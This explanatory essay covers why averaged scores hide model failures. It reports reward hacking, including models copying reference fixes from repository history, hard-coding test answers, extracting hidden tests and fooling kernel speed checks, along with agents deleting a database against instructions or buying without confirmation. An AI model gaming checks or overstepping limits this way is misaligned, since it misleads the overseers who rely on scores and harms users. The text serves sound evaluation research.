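# Why aggregate metrics miss failures that are obvious to human readers

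## How an output becomes a number, and what is lost on the way

An aggregate metric is one number that summarises many separate scores, usually by averaging them. Developers of language models (programs that generate text and increasingly also run commands and edit files) rely on such numbers both in training and before a release. In training, the score serves as the reward that the model is trained to increase. Before a release, developers run the model on a benchmark, a fixed set of tasks with a fixed method of scoring, and compare its success rate with the previous version's. The model's output for each prompt or task can be anything from a single answer to a long series of actions. Either the reward or the success rate can look good even when anyone who reads a few outputs can see that something is wrong, for example that a program the model wrote contains the answers to the tests, or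 that its reply to a customer is abusive.

People have good reasons to rely on averages. Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents* describes teams without automated tests that hear from users that the product feels worse after a change, and can only guess and check. It also says that reading outputs by hand is slow and does not scale. Average success rates therefore dominate the evaluation of agents, which are models that act through tools. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) grants that the average gives developers a clear target to optimise, but objects that it obscures how an agent behaves. This information is lost in stages, and it helps to know what is lost at each one.

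### Four steps from rollout to average

Suppose someone asks a coding agent to fix a shop's program that miscalculates shipping costs for orders abroad. The agent opens some files, changes a function, runs a few tests and writes a closing message. A rollout is one complete attempt like this, whether in training or evaluation.

Software around the agent first records the rollout as a transcript of the instructions, the model's visible reasoning, the actions, their results and the final answer. This is the fullest account anyone will have, but it already has gaps. *Log analysis is necessary for credible evaluation of AI agents* (Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) notes that the instructions can be hard to reconstruct because they come partly from the benchmark, partly from the tools and prompts wrapped around the model, and partly from the model's provider. The transcript may also lack some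 of the model's reasoning, and it leaves out whatever happens after the last action, such as the shop's next hundred orders or the customer's reaction to the message.

A grader then turns the output into a score. It may be a set of unit tests (small programs that check whether code gives the expected results), an answer key, a reward model trained to predict people's ratings, or an LLM judge, which is another language model following a written rubric. A grader covers only part of the transcript or of the state in which the agent left its environment, as Anthropic notes, and for coding tasks that part is often small. SWE-bench Verified, a widely used benchmark built from real bug reports, runs the project's test suite on the repaired code. A solution passes if the failing tests now succeed and nothing that worked before has broken. *Dependency Fabrication in Repository Deployment Agents* (2026),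 a study of agents that set up software projects, similarly tests the final state of the agent's container, an isolated copy of a machine, exactly once. The researchers keep the exit status and the end of the printed output, and label the run based on that test. They examined the traces of only a subset of runs to check this approach.

This is usually called outcome-only evaluation, which means scoring the final result without looking at how the agent reached it. The choice is defensible. Anthropic often recommends grading what the agent produced rather than the path it took, because agents regularly find valid routes that the test's designers did not foresee, and a check on the route would penalize them. But the score then doesn't distinguish between different routes to the same result. Kirgis and colleagues observe that a successful bug fix might reflect understanding, or the agent might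 have copied the patch from the project's saved history.

Careful designers test their graders. *TerminalWorld* (2026), a benchmark of command-line tasks, ran each set of tests twice: once after executing a reference solution, when every test had to pass, and once after doing nothing, when every test had to fail. This catches tests that reject a correct solution or accept an untouched machine. The two runs don't show whether the tests would also accept a program that returns the expected values without computing them.

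The third step reduces the grader's findings to a score, often 1 for a pass and 0 for a failure, and discards the reasons. An agent that fails because of a small syntax error and an agent that fails by deleting a whole branch of the project's history both receive 0, though Kirgis and colleagues rightly treat them as entirely different risks. A zero may not mean that the agent failed, because the testing machinery can crash. *SWE-Residual* (2026), a study of coding agents that take over unfinished work, therefore counts a zero as a failed attempt only if the tests ran and returned a result. A pass can also be ambiguous. *Dependency Fabrication in Repository Deployment Agents* includes probe projects that no legitimate setup can make pass, so it counts a pass on those as cheating and a pass on an ordinary control project as success.

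Last, someone averages the scores:

M = (1/n) Σ g(xᵢ)

Here n is the number of rollouts, xᵢ is the transcript of rollout number i, g is the grader, and the sum runs over all n rollouts. The formula also applies outside coding tests. In an A/B test, which gives two versions of a product to randomly chosen groups of users and compares averages, xᵢ may be one conversation and g(xᵢ) may be 1 if the user approved of it. In every case M drops the index i, so a reader cannot tell from M which rollouts failed, or whether the failures fall within one slice, a subset of the data with some shared feature such as one language or one type of user.

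### How much can share one number

The formula loses information both in g and in the sum. A deterministic grader gives the same score to any two transcripts that match in the part it receives, however much they differ elsewhere. Averaging then hides which tasks failed. With 100 tasks and pass-or-fail scores, about 5.4 × 10²⁰ different patterns of passes and failures give M = 0.80.

Most of those patterns differ in ways that nobody would care about, but some differences matter a good deal. Take an agent that solves the same 80 tasks on every attempt and never solves the other 20, and compare it with one that has an 80 per cent chance on each task. Both average 0.80. A user can learn what to keep away from the steady agent, and can learn nothing of the kind about the erratic one. Rabanser and colleagues propose a separate measure for this, outcome consistency:

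C = (1/T) Σ (2pₜ − 1)²

T is the number of tasks and pₜ is the agent's success rate on task t over repeated attempts. For the steady agent, every pₜ is 1 or 0, so each term equals 1 and C = 1. For the erratic agent, each term is (1.6 − 1)² = 0.36, so C = 0.36.

Kirgis and colleagues found a real example in τ-Bench Airline, a benchmark in which an agent plays an airline's customer service and a second model plays the customer. They scored each agent by the share of tasks it solved in all five attempts. Two older models, Gemini 2.5 Flash and GPT-4 Turbo, scored roughly the same. The researchers then took 13 tasks in which the simulated customer pushes for something the airline's policy forbids, and used an LLM judge to look for cases where the agent gave in. GPT-4 Turbo was roughly four times as likely as Gemini 2.5 Flash to grant an improper credit, refund or upgrade. With only 13 tasks, that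 factor is a rough estimate, but an airline comparing the two models by their overall scores alone would not have seen the difference.

### Two versions that both score 0.80

In a hypothetical case, a developer gives two versions of a model the same 100 coding tasks, with one rollout per task, and each version passes 80.

Version A solves 80 tasks properly and fails 20. Version B solves 70 properly and passes another 10 by returning hard-coded answers. For example, the tests for the shipping task check three orders, so version B writes a function that contains those three totals and returns nonsense for any other order. In two rollouts, it also insults the user in its closing message.

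Leave the insults aside for a moment and count only the code. A false pass is an output that the grader accepts and a competent reader rejects, and a false fail is the reverse. If p is the share of outputs that such a reader would accept, then

M = p + (false passes − false fails)/n

This gives 0.80 + 0 for version A and 0.70 + 0.10 for version B. A version that solved 85 tasks properly but lost 5 of them to an overly strict test would also score 0.80, so M alone cannot distinguish the three.

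| Step | What remains afterwards | What the step hid about version B |
|---|---|---|
| Recording | Instructions, actions, results, messages, visible reasoning | Any unrecorded reasoning behind the hard-coding; how the two users took the insults |
| Grading a part | The program's behaviour on the test inputs | The code with the answers typed into it; both insulting messages |
| Scoring | A 1 or a 0 for each task | The details of the test log, such as ten programs that finished suspiciously fast |
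| Averaging | 0.80 | Which ten passes were false, and whether they all came from one kind of task |

Most of the information is lost at the second step, and better statistics later cannot recover it. A developer who replaced M with a separate average for each slice might notice something odd about the ten fast programs' tasks, but the averages would still not reveal the insults, because no score depended on them.

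In 1973 Francis Anscombe published four datasets of eleven points each that show how much a summary can hide. After rounding, all four have a mean x of 9, a mean y of 7.50, a correlation of 0.816 and a best-fitting line of y = 3 + 0.5x, but their plots look very different. One is a loose cloud around a line, one is a smooth curve, and one is a straight line with a single stray point. The last is a vertical stack of ten points plus one point far to the right, which produces the whole correlation. Anscombe was attacking the belief that "numerical calculations are exact, but graphs are rough", as Scientific American quotes him.

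If anything, the problem is worse for model outputs than for Anscombe's data. Anscombe's reader has the data and only needs to plot them. But a plot of version B's scores would show 80 ones and 20 zeros, the same as version A's, so someone has to read the transcripts to see the difference.

### What makes a failure obvious

A failure is obvious if a competent reader of the output notices it without being told to look for it. Readers catch such failures partly because they see the whole output, the code and the closing message together, while the grader receives only the test results.

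A human reader also doesn't decide in advance what to look for. Yanai and Lercher (2020), in *A hypothesis is a liability*, tested whether this matters when people analyse data. They gave students an invented dataset with the body mass index and daily step count of 1,786 people. Some students were asked to test three specific hypotheses and to report anything else they could conclude. The others were asked only what they could conclude. A plot of the two variables showed a waving gorilla. The odds of finding it were 4.8 times as high among the students without hypotheses (P = 0.034), though the estimate is imprecise because the study had only 33 students.

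Felin, Koenderink and colleagues (2021), in *The data-hypothesis relationship*, doubted that missing an irrelevant gorilla resembles missing a scientific insight. Yanai and Lercher (2021), in *The data-hypothesis conversation*, replied that the gorilla only showed whether the students had plotted their data. The objection has some force for claims about scientific discovery, but less for grading, where the concern is whether anyone looked at the output. A unit test checks only what it specifies, much like the students with three hypotheses, but those students were also invited to report anything else.

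In the same reply, Yanai and Lercher insist that a person exploring data with an open mind still needs a rich background of expectations to recognise the unexpected. Much of the background that transcript readers bring consists of norms that nobody wrote into the grader. A programmer knows that a function in production code should not contain the answers to its own tests, and everyone knows that customer service should not insult customers. A failure is obvious only to someone who knows the relevant norms, so a reader who cannot program may see nothing wrong with the hard-coded function.

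Unwritten norms have also mattered in deployed systems. Rabanser and colleagues list three agents or chatbots that internal assessments had judged capable before deployment. Replit's coding assistant deleted a production database despite instructions forbidding it, OpenAI's Operator made a purchase without the user's confirmation, and a New York City chatbot gave businesses illegal advice. *Designing for Doubt* (2026), which argues for agents that stop when they are unsure, traces all three failures to systems that went ahead when a precondition was unmet, with no evaluation metric to catch the problem. Common product metrics may even discourage caution, since an agent that asks more questions scores worse on turn efficiency even when the questions are warranted.

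An obvious failure can leave a good number standing through four mechanisms:

- Exploitation: the model finds an exploit, a way of getting a high score without doing the intended task, and training that reinforces it (reward hacking) raises the number by spreading the failure.
- Dilution: the failure does lower some scores, but it is so rare that the average barely moves.
- A score for the wrong quality: the metric accurately measures a proxy, a measurable quantity that stands in for what people want, while the output is bad in some other respect.
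- No score at all: nobody has built a measure for the quality in question, so the failure changes no number.

Someone checking a good result would first ask whether the rise in the score is real, then whether the average could have shown a rare failure, then which quality the score measures, and finally what was not scored. The next sections cover the mechanisms in that order.

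## Telling improvement from exploitation when the reward rises

Reinforcement learning uses rewards to train a model, making attempts like the high-scoring ones more likely. Developers track the average reward during training and hope it rises. But a false pass earns the same reward as a real solution, so training reinforces the behavior behind both, and the average rises whether the model is producing more real solutions or more false passes.

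Over one weekend in 2026, a training run of Poolside's coding model Laguna M.1 gained 20% on SWE-Bench Pro, a benchmark made from real issues in public software projects. The new score of about 64% would have put the model first on the leaderboard, above much bigger ones. Adams, Patankar and Martin (2026), in *Through the looking glass of benchmark hacking*, recount that the team became suspicious because no other benchmark showed the jump. The model had been searching the projects' saved history, which still contained the reference fixes. A real improvement in fixing bugs could have produced the same score.

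### How many of the successes are exploits

Suppose that a fraction s of the attempts at a task are honest solutions, a fraction e are exploits, and the rest fail. The grader passes e + s of the attempts, and the exploit share of those passes is

e/(e + s)

Suppose a model uses a working exploit in 1% of its attempts at every task. On a task that it solves honestly 40% of the time, exploits make up 1/41 of the passes, or 2.4%. On a task that it solves honestly only 0.1% of the time, they make up 1/1.1, or 91%, because honest passes are so rare. Once the honest solve rate falls below the exploit rate, a pass is more likely to be an exploit than a solution, so a pass on one of the hardest tasks is evidence of an exploit.

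Training on these passes raises the overall share of exploits even if it never reinforces exploits more than genuine solutions on the same task. Both earn the same reward, so we can assume that training multiplies their rates on a given task by the same factor. That factor can reach about 2 on the easier task and, say, 50 on the hard one.

| | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Easier task: honest solutions, exploits | 40%, 1% | 80%, 2% |
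| Hard task: honest solutions, exploits | 0.1%, 1% | 5%, 50% |
| Average pass rate | 21% | 68.5% |
| Exploit share of all passes | 4.8% | 38% |

The model in this example has improved, since its honest success rate, averaged over the two tasks, has doubled. But most of the rise in the reward comes from exploits on the hard task, and the average pass rate doesn't show this. The assumption of equal growth is also probably generous, because searching the saved history works on every task with the same leak, while an honest solution to one task may be of little use on the next.

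The exploit rate may also rise with task difficulty. Rogero (2026), in *The State of Reward Hacking in AI*, a review for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, cites a benchmark on which models that had not exploited the standard tasks sometimes exploited harder variants. Rogero finds mixed evidence on whether more capable models exploit more often, so a model's general ability does not reliably predict its exploit rate.

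*Reward hacking is swamping model intelligence gains*, Jain's June 2026 post for the code-editor company Cursor, describes an auditing agent that read a model's attempts at SWE-bench Pro. The agent judged that in 63% of the successes of Claude Opus 4.8 Max, the model had retrieved the existing fix instead of deriving one. The figure depends on the agent's judgement, and the model might have solved some of those tasks without the fix. Even so, the pass rate was a poor measure of how often the model worked out a repair.

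### Exploits that appear during training

Closing a known leak before training may not be enough. The *Qwen3-Coder-Next Technical Report* (2026) describes how the model's developers removed the usual traces of later fixes from each project. Late in reinforcement learning, their agents found other ways to get information about the fixes, such as reconnecting the local copy to the public one or downloading the project again. Agents need the network to install packages and read documentation, so cutting it off was impractical. The developers instead blocked any command that combined a repository's address with a network tool, and told the agent why the command had failed. After inspecting trajectories by hand, they judged that this had effectively eliminated the exploits.

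With the block in place, the agents' average number of turns per task also grew from 50 to 130, which the developers interpret as an emerging ability to work through long tasks. More turns don't necessarily mean more skill, but the example shows why a whole training run shouldn't be dismissed because it contains exploits, since agents can learn real skills while also exploiting the reward.

The *MiMo-V2-Flash Technical Report* (2026) describes the same kind of leak in the official SWE-bench files and warns that it could inflate both the training reward and the evaluation. The report tracks the exploit directly in a training experiment with an older model, Qwen3-32B, by counting commands that search a project's full history. This count is easy to compute and can be plotted beside the reward, but it includes attempts that found nothing and misses any exploit that uses other commands.

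Exploits learned on one kind of task can carry over to another. In *Countdown-Code* (2026), researchers fine-tuned models on synthetic examples, then trained them by reinforcement learning in an environment with exploitable tests. They measured how often the models hacked the reward on HumanEval, a separate set of short programming problems. For Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, the rate rose from 3% before either stage of training to 38% after both. Qwen3-8B was still at 3% after fine-tuning but reached 17% after reinforcement learning. The models also used different kinds of exploits on HumanEval than in the training environment, so they had learned something more general than a single exploit.

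A further possibility is that training teaches a model to work out what its grader wants and to act on it. Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs*, call this reward-seeking. They tested for it by fine-tuning two copies of the same model on invented documents. In the documents for the first copy, the grader rewards one coding style and the company's leadership prefers the opposite style; the second copy's documents reverse the two. The researchers then measured

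grader gap = (rate of the style when the grader rewards it) − (rate of the same style when the grader rewards the opposite)

A positive gap means that the model sides with the grader. Across checkpoints, or saved stages, of a training run of OpenAI's o3 model without safety training, the gap trended upward, while the corresponding gaps between other authorities stayed near zero. To check the method, Højmark and colleagues applied it to a model that Redwood Research had trained to exploit graders. The average gap was 86 points, compared with 33 for the unmodified version. They distinguish reward-seeking from reward hacking, since a model can do either without the other. But they point out that a reward-seeking model and a well-meaning one can behave identically while being graded. In that case, even someone who reads the graded outputs would find nothing wrong.

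### When the score is quality plus error

Many graders return a number on a scale instead of a pass or a fail. A reward model's rating is one example and a program's running time is another. For such graders it helps to write

score = quality + grader error

Suppose quality and error are independent, and each is normally distributed with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. The score, which is their sum, then has a standard deviation of √2, or about 1.41. The largest of 100 draws from a standard normal distribution averages 2.51, so the highest of 100 scores averages √2 × 2.51 ≈ 3.55. Since quality and error vary equally, each contributes half of that on average, about 1.77.

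The winning output is therefore good, but its score overstates its quality by a factor of two. A perfect grader would have picked outputs with an average quality of 2.51. If the error has variance σ² and quality has variance 1, the error's share of a high score is σ²/(1 + σ²). Halving the error's standard deviation from 1 to 0.5 cuts that share from a half to a fifth.

In this simple model, quality keeps rising with selection, only more slowly than the score. With real reward models, quality can fall. In work first released in 2022, Gao and colleagues introduced the term overoptimisation for the point at which further optimisation of a proxy makes the true objective worse. Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024), in *Catastrophic Goodhart*, summarise the finding in terms of KL divergence, a measure of how far training has moved a model's output probabilities from those of the starting model.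 If the divergence grows too large while the reward is imperfect, true performance begins to fall. Independent, normally distributed errors can't produce this fall. Possible causes include a trade-off in which outputs gain error at the expense of quality, or errors that are occasionally enormous.

Kwa and colleagues studied errors with heavy tails, meaning that the probability of extreme values shrinks more slowly than any exponential function. For example, the error might exceed any value x above 1 with probability 1/x², while quality follows a standard normal distribution. In that case, selecting harder for high reward eventually lowers average quality.

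| Selection | Normal error: mean winning score, mean quality | Heavy-tailed error: median winning score, mean quality |
|---|---|---|
| Best of 100 | 3.55, 1.77 | about 12, about 0.3 |
| Best of 10,000 | 5.45, 2.72 | about 120, about 0.03 |

When the error is heavy-tailed, the highest-scoring output nearly always has an unusually large error, and its quality is close to that of an output picked at random. Kwa and colleagues prove more generally that, under certain conditions on the distributions of quality and error, the expected quality of outputs above a score threshold approaches the average for all outputs as the threshold rises. If the error is independent of quality and its tail is light enough, expected quality instead grows without limit.

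Developers commonly penalise KL divergence to keep a trained model close to its starting point, but this may not prevent the problem when the errors are heavy-tailed. Raising the probability of some set of outputs from q to a small but much larger value α adds roughly α log(α/q) to the KL divergence. In the example above, about one output in a million has an error over 1,000. Making such outputs 1% of the total raises the average score by at least 10 points but adds only 0.01 × log(10,000) ≈ 0.09 to the divergence. If the scores were normal with a standard deviation of 1, the same divergence would allow an increase of about 0.4. In the heavy-tailed case, 99% of the outputs are unchanged, and a person who read 100 outputs would expect to find one exploit.

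To test whether actual errors are heavy-tailed, Kwa and colleagues used two open reward models to score random text and a chat model's responses, and searched for inputs with unusually high rewards. Most of the distributions looked roughly normal, and one was ambiguous. The search found rewards too small, and inputs too improbable, for the strategy to work. These results are somewhat reassuring, but light-tailed scores only suggest light-tailed errors, and the researchers doubt that errors are independent of quality in practice.

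Learned reward models can also fail in less dramatic ways. Rogero recounts that OpenAI built a reward model to encourage a "Nerdy" persona, and that it gave higher scores to outputs that mentioned goblins and similar creatures. The models trained with it mentioned these creatures more often, and later models trained on their outputs became fixated on the creatures. The reward model scored these outputs as improvements, but people reading them could see how often goblins came up.

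Kwa and colleagues use "catastrophic Goodhart" for the case in which the score grows without limit but quality does not, and they note that a bounded reward rules it out. A pass-or-fail test is bounded, though it still has the e/(e + s) problem. A measured speedup has no upper limit, so one program that skips its work can outweigh many that do theirs.

### Sakana AI's hundredfold speedups

In February 2025 the Tokyo company Sakana AI announced its AI CUDA Engineer, which used language models to rewrite ordinary machine-learning code as CUDA kernels, small programs that run on a graphics chip. The system then repeatedly varied the kernels and selected the fastest. Sakana claimed speedups of 10 to 100 times.

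A Twitter user who examined some of the kernels found that the system had avoided the correctness check in several cases, according to Jack Clark's newsletter Import AI (2025). Third parties could not reproduce the claimed gains. Sakana acknowledged that its method could "find ways to trick the verification sandbox", according to an update to the news report *Sakana AI Claims Its "AI CUDA Engineer" Can Deliver 10-100× Performance Gains* (2025). Its chief executive, David Ha, told Nikkei Asia that preliminary results put the real gain "closer to the 10% to 100% level", where 100% means twice as fast (quoted in Techmeme's *Sakana CEO David Ha says its AI CUDA Engineer "cheated"*).

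Later that year, the company's researchers published a more careful study, *Towards Robust Agentic CUDA Kernel Benchmarking, Verification, and Optimization* (Lange, Sun and colleagues, 2025). They ran a new version of the system on 200 tasks from KernelBench, a standard benchmark for such programs. The average speedup was 3.13 times, but it fell to 1.49 times when they excluded the tasks with known loopholes. Some kernels that passed the benchmark's checks showed fake speedups of 50 to 120 times.

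A few fake speedups can more than double the mean. If 193 tasks had an average speedup of 1.49 and seven kernels had a fake speedup of 50, the ordinary mean over all 200 would be about 3.2. The actual mix of results was surely less tidy, but a handful of extreme values would have affected the median much less than the mean.

Most of the loopholes were in the benchmark. Lange and colleagues report that METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, had judged about 40 of KernelBench's 250 tasks problematic, for reasons such as outputs that barely changed with the input. KernelBench also tested each program on only one input configuration. *KernelBench v0.1*, a revision by the benchmark's developers at Stanford's Scaling Intelligence Lab, lists programs that never call the kernel they contain and programs that do no work, and adds guidance on checking whether a claimed speedup is plausible. Someone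 looking only at a table of speedups would have ranked such programs first, though a programmer could recognise the failures by reading the code.

### One model, three time horizons

In June 2025, METR reported that OpenAI's o3 exploited the scoring in 30.4% of its runs on RE-Bench, a set of AI research tasks. METR also tried different wordings of the instructions, and Rogero reprints the rates. The model exploited the task in 80% of runs under the original wording, and the rate was still 80% when METR added a request not to cheat. It was 70% when METR asked the model not to reward hack, and also 70% when METR told it that its work would help Alzheimer's research. When METR asked for methods that the task's designer had likely intended, the rate was 95%.

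Those rates suggest that a prohibition does little, but when Poolside told its agent not to copy existing solutions, it saw a measurable decrease in exploits, though some remained. According to Adams and colleagues, such an instruction also makes the rule explicit, so it is fair to penalise a model for breaking it.

In June 2026 METR evaluated OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol before its release and couldn't produce a usable measurement. METR's main measure is the 50% time horizon. METR records how long skilled people take on each task, then estimates the task length at which the model succeeds half the time. The evaluation used Time Horizon 1.1, a suite of software tasks. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI's new flagship model GPT-5.6 Sol cheats on software tests*, the suite has 228 tasks, only five of them designed to take 16 hours or more.

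METR defined cheating as exploiting bugs in the test environment or using strategies that the task disallows. GPT-5.6 Sol had the highest detected cheating rate of any public model that METR had evaluated with the same agent software. In one task the model obtained information about hidden tests, and in another it extracted hidden source code that described the expected answer. METR had access to the model's raw reasoning, but its summary doesn't explain how it flagged runs as cheating. That matters because, as METR acknowledges, the result depends heavily on how it detects and treats these attempts.

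| Treatment of runs with cheating | 50% time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count as failures (METR's standard method) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discard | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count as successes | over 270 hours | not given |

Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it* says that 11.3 hours is roughly on par with Claude Opus 4.6, an earlier Anthropic model, and that 270 hours is nearly seven working weeks. METR did not consider any of the three figures a robust measurement.

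Counting the exploited runs as failures assumes that the model would have failed without the exploit, which may underrate it. It may also overrate the model if some exploits went undetected. Counting the runs as successes credits the model with work it may not have done, and the resulting estimate lies far outside the range in which METR trusts its tasks. Discarding the runs left METR with no data for several informative long tasks. This is expected from the e/(e + s) calculation, because if exploits make up most of the successes on the hardest tasks, removing them leaves little evidence of success on the tasks that matter most to the measurement.

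The estimate is especially sensitive to how exploits are scored because there are few long tasks. Suppose a model attempts each of the five longest tasks once, solves one honestly, exploits three and fails one. Its success rate on them is 20% if exploits count as failures and 80% if they count as successes. At 80%, the task length at which the model would succeed half the time can only be estimated by extrapolating beyond the longest tasks.

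METR concluded from the long-term trend and from benchmark scores supplied by OpenAI that GPT-5.6 Sol's software and research abilities were not significantly beyond the state of the art. This judgement could not replace the missing measurement. Asking whether the model knew it was breaking a rule would not help either. NIST, the US standards institute, argued in late 2025 that a measurement's validity depends on whether a solution violates the evaluator's intent. An evaluator can therefore decide that a run doesn't count without settling what the model's motives were.

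### Four checks on a rising curve

A sudden jump, like Poolside's, is the easiest sign to notice. It justifies reading transcripts from just before and just after it, but it doesn't prove exploitation, because ordinary growth can look sudden too. Suppose an exploit begins in 0.1% of attempts and training doubles its odds every ten steps. It appears in about 3% of attempts after 50 steps, which is easy to miss, and in about half after 100 steps. A useful skill that spread the same way would produce the same curve. A smooth curve doesn't rule out exploitation either, since an exploit that spreads slowly produces no jump.

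Another check is to group the tasks by the model's pass rate before the rise and see which group gained most. Gains concentrated on tasks the model almost never solved are suspicious, because e/(e + s) is higher when s is small. However, real progress also shows up on such tasks, and the calculation needs the current s, which may have grown. A developer can estimate it by closing the suspected leak and running the same tasks again. If the pass rate on the hard tasks falls from 30% to 1%, nearly all of those passes depended on whatever the developer removed.

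Jain reports such a rerun, in which the scores of Claude Opus 4.8 Max dropped sharply after Cursor sealed the projects' history and restricted internet access. NIST cites a similar finding by Scale AI, which saw performance fall by about 15% after blocking a website that hosted many benchmarks. A drop like this shows that the agent depended on the blocked resource, but not that every use of it was an exploit. Agents also look up documentation and related work, so evaluators have to judge separately which uses are legitimate.

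Some results exceed a known limit. A graphics chip, for instance, can do only so many operations per second and move only so many bytes. *Improving Efficiency of GPU Kernel Optimization Agents using a Domain-Specific Language* (2026) uses this to compute a lower bound on a program's running time:

t = max(operations ÷ peak operations per second, bytes ÷ memory bandwidth)

The researchers flag any program whose running time falls more than 10% below the bound. If the bound is right, such a program can't have done all the expected work, so the check can catch exploits no one anticipated. But a program that uses lower-precision arithmetic may legitimately beat a bound calculated for higher precision, so the researchers base this check on a half-precision estimate. The bounds may also contain mistakes because a language model calculated them.

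Staying within the physical limit is little evidence that a speedup is real. If the original program takes 10 milliseconds and the limit is 1 millisecond, the check flags anything under 0.9 milliseconds. A program that skips half the work and finishes in 2 milliseconds passes the check with a false fivefold speedup. Most qualities of a model's output also have no physical limit, although a pass on a deliberately impossible test can similarly reveal exploitation.

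The most widely applicable check is a second score that ought to rise if the improvement is real. *Reward Hacking in Self-Improving Code Agents* applied this check to thousands of attempts by agents to optimise graphics-chip programs and algorithms, using a separate set of real tasks to detect when an agent had improved a proxy without improving the true objective. If the second score stays flat, the gain doesn't extend to whatever that score measures. The model may have exploited the first test, or it may have learned something real but narrow, such as how to fix bugs in one programming language.

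Rising scores on two benchmarks are reassuring only if the benchmarks don't share a weakness. Poolside's other benchmarks happened not to show the jump. When Adams and colleagues looked further, they found the same unpruned project history in Multi-SWE-bench, and a more limited version of the leak in SWE-bench Multilingual. A model that had learned to search that history could have scored higher on those benchmarks too, and the matching gains would have seemed to confirm a real improvement.

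## Working out whether an average can show a rare failure

A flat score can mislead people, just as a false rise can. Even if the score is accurate, it may be no evidence against a rare failure, because the failure would hardly have moved it. Before taking comfort from a flat score, it helps to calculate how much the failure would have changed the score.

If a failure affects a fraction p of outputs and costs d points on average each time, the mean falls by

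p × d

Either factor can be very small, and d can be zero. In the earlier example, no test checked version B's closing messages, so version B would have scored 0.80 even if every closing message had insulted the user.

### A fault in 0.8% of answers

In a hypothetical case, a fault ruins a random 0.8% of a model's answers on a benchmark with a 70% pass rate. Each ruined answer scores 0, but 30% of them would have failed anyway, so each loses 70 points on average. The mean falls by 0.008 × 70 = 0.56 points, to 69.44%.

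To see whether anyone would notice, we need to know how much the score varies by chance. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, treats the questions in a benchmark as a random sample from a much larger pool of possible questions. A pass rate of s measured on n questions then has a standard error of

√(s(1 − s)/n)

For a score of 70% on 500 questions, the standard error is about 2 points, almost four times the fall in the score. If the old and new versions each answer a separate set of 500 questions, the standard error of the difference between their scores is about 2.9 points, because both scores vary.

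Researchers usually want an 80% chance of detecting a real difference and accept a 5% chance of a false alarm. The number of answers needed from each version is then

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × (variance of old scores + variance of new scores)/(p × d)²

Here each variance is about 0.21 and p × d is 0.0056, so n is about 105,000. Miller suggests that new benchmarks should have at least 1,000 questions, which is enough to detect a 3-point difference under his assumptions.

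Comparing the two versions question by question reduces the number of answers needed, because it no longer matters that some questions are harder than others. But a model's answer to the same question also varies between attempts. In one of Miller's examples, this variation accounts for two thirds of the variance in scores. If the proportion were the same here, this comparison would still require about 70,000 answers per version. If the developer could also control the randomness, so that the two versions gave identical answers except where the fault occurred, about 1,400 would be enough. That is hard to arrange, since most updates change many answers in harmless ways.

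The same calculation can show how large a fault could go undetected in a test of a given size. If both versions score exactly 70% on separate sets of 500 questions, the 95% confidence interval for the difference is about ±5.7 points. A fault that ruined 8% of answers would lower the true score by 5.6 points, which is still compatible with two identical scores.

Real uncertainty is often greater than the reported standard error. Miller found that accounting for the grouping of questions by passage tripled the standard error on DROP, a reading test. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) cites a finding by Messing that typical evaluation software reports standard errors 40 to 60% too small. If the reported error is half the true one, detecting the same fault takes four times as many answers as calculated.

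### What a person reading 300 outputs would find

Now suppose that someone reads 300 random outputs from the faulty version, and that the fault is recognisable on sight, like a Thai word in the middle of an English sentence. The chance of meeting at least one case is

1 − (1 − 0.008)³⁰⁰ ≈ 91%

The reader needs far fewer outputs than the benchmark to detect the fault, and perhaps only one case, because the fault looks different from an ordinary mistake. The benchmark counts a ruined answer as one more failure among the 30% that occur anyway, so it can reveal the fault only through an excess of failures. If a fault becomes ten times rarer, the reader needs about ten times as many outputs, but a comparison of averages needs about a hundred times as many.

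| Share of answers ruined | Fall in the mean | Answers needed per version | Chance of a case among 300 outputs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16% | 11.2 points | about 280 | over 99.9% |
| 8% | 5.6 points | about 1,100 | over 99.9% |
| 0.8% | 0.56 points | about 105,000 | 91% |
| 0.08% | 0.056 points | about 10.5 million | 21% |

The advantage disappears when readers can't recognise the fault. Someone who doesn't know the right date won't notice a wrong one in a fluent paragraph, though checking against an answer key may catch it at once.

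Reading also has a limit, as the last row shows. If someone reads n outputs and finds no cases of a fault, the highest rate compatible with that result at 95% confidence is the value of p that solves (1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05. This gives p ≈ 3/n, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3. Statisticians call this the rule of three. After 300 clean outputs, the rate could still be 1%, so the reader would need about 375 clean outputs to rule out the 0.8% fault.

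Medical researchers use the rule for side effects that never appeared in a trial. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects*, a framework for weighing the harms of treatments, recommends it for samples of more than 30, and also recommends considering how thorough the search for harm was. For model outputs, if a reader notices only half the failures, the limit doubles to 6/n. *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals*, which is about drug safety, warns that using the limit to assign a frequency can make an unobserved side effect look more common than it is. It also applies the rule to subgroups. Ten thousand clean model outputs limit the overall failure rate to about 0.03%, but if only 60 of them are in Thai, the rate in Thai could still be 5%.

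### Three bugs at Anthropic

In early August 2025, users began complaining that Claude was giving worse answers. According to Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* (2025), the company could not at first distinguish these reports from normal variation in feedback. It opened an investigation in late August, when the complaints had become more frequent and persistent, and found three separate bugs in the systems that run its models.

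The first bug began on 5 August and sent some Claude Sonnet 4 requests to servers that Anthropic had set up for much longer inputs. It affected 0.8% of Sonnet 4 requests at first. On 29 August, a routine change to how Anthropic distributed requests among its servers caused many more to be misrouted, and the share reached 16% in the worst hour, on 31 August.

The second bug began on 25 August, when a misconfiguration on some servers caused the model to occasionally give a high probability to words or characters that should almost never appear in that context. An English answer might contain Thai or Chinese characters, and a program might contain an obvious syntax error. The bug affected Opus 4, Opus 4.1 and Sonnet 4. Anthropic mentions only "a small subset of users" and gives no rate for this bug, since the 0.8% figure refers to the misrouting.

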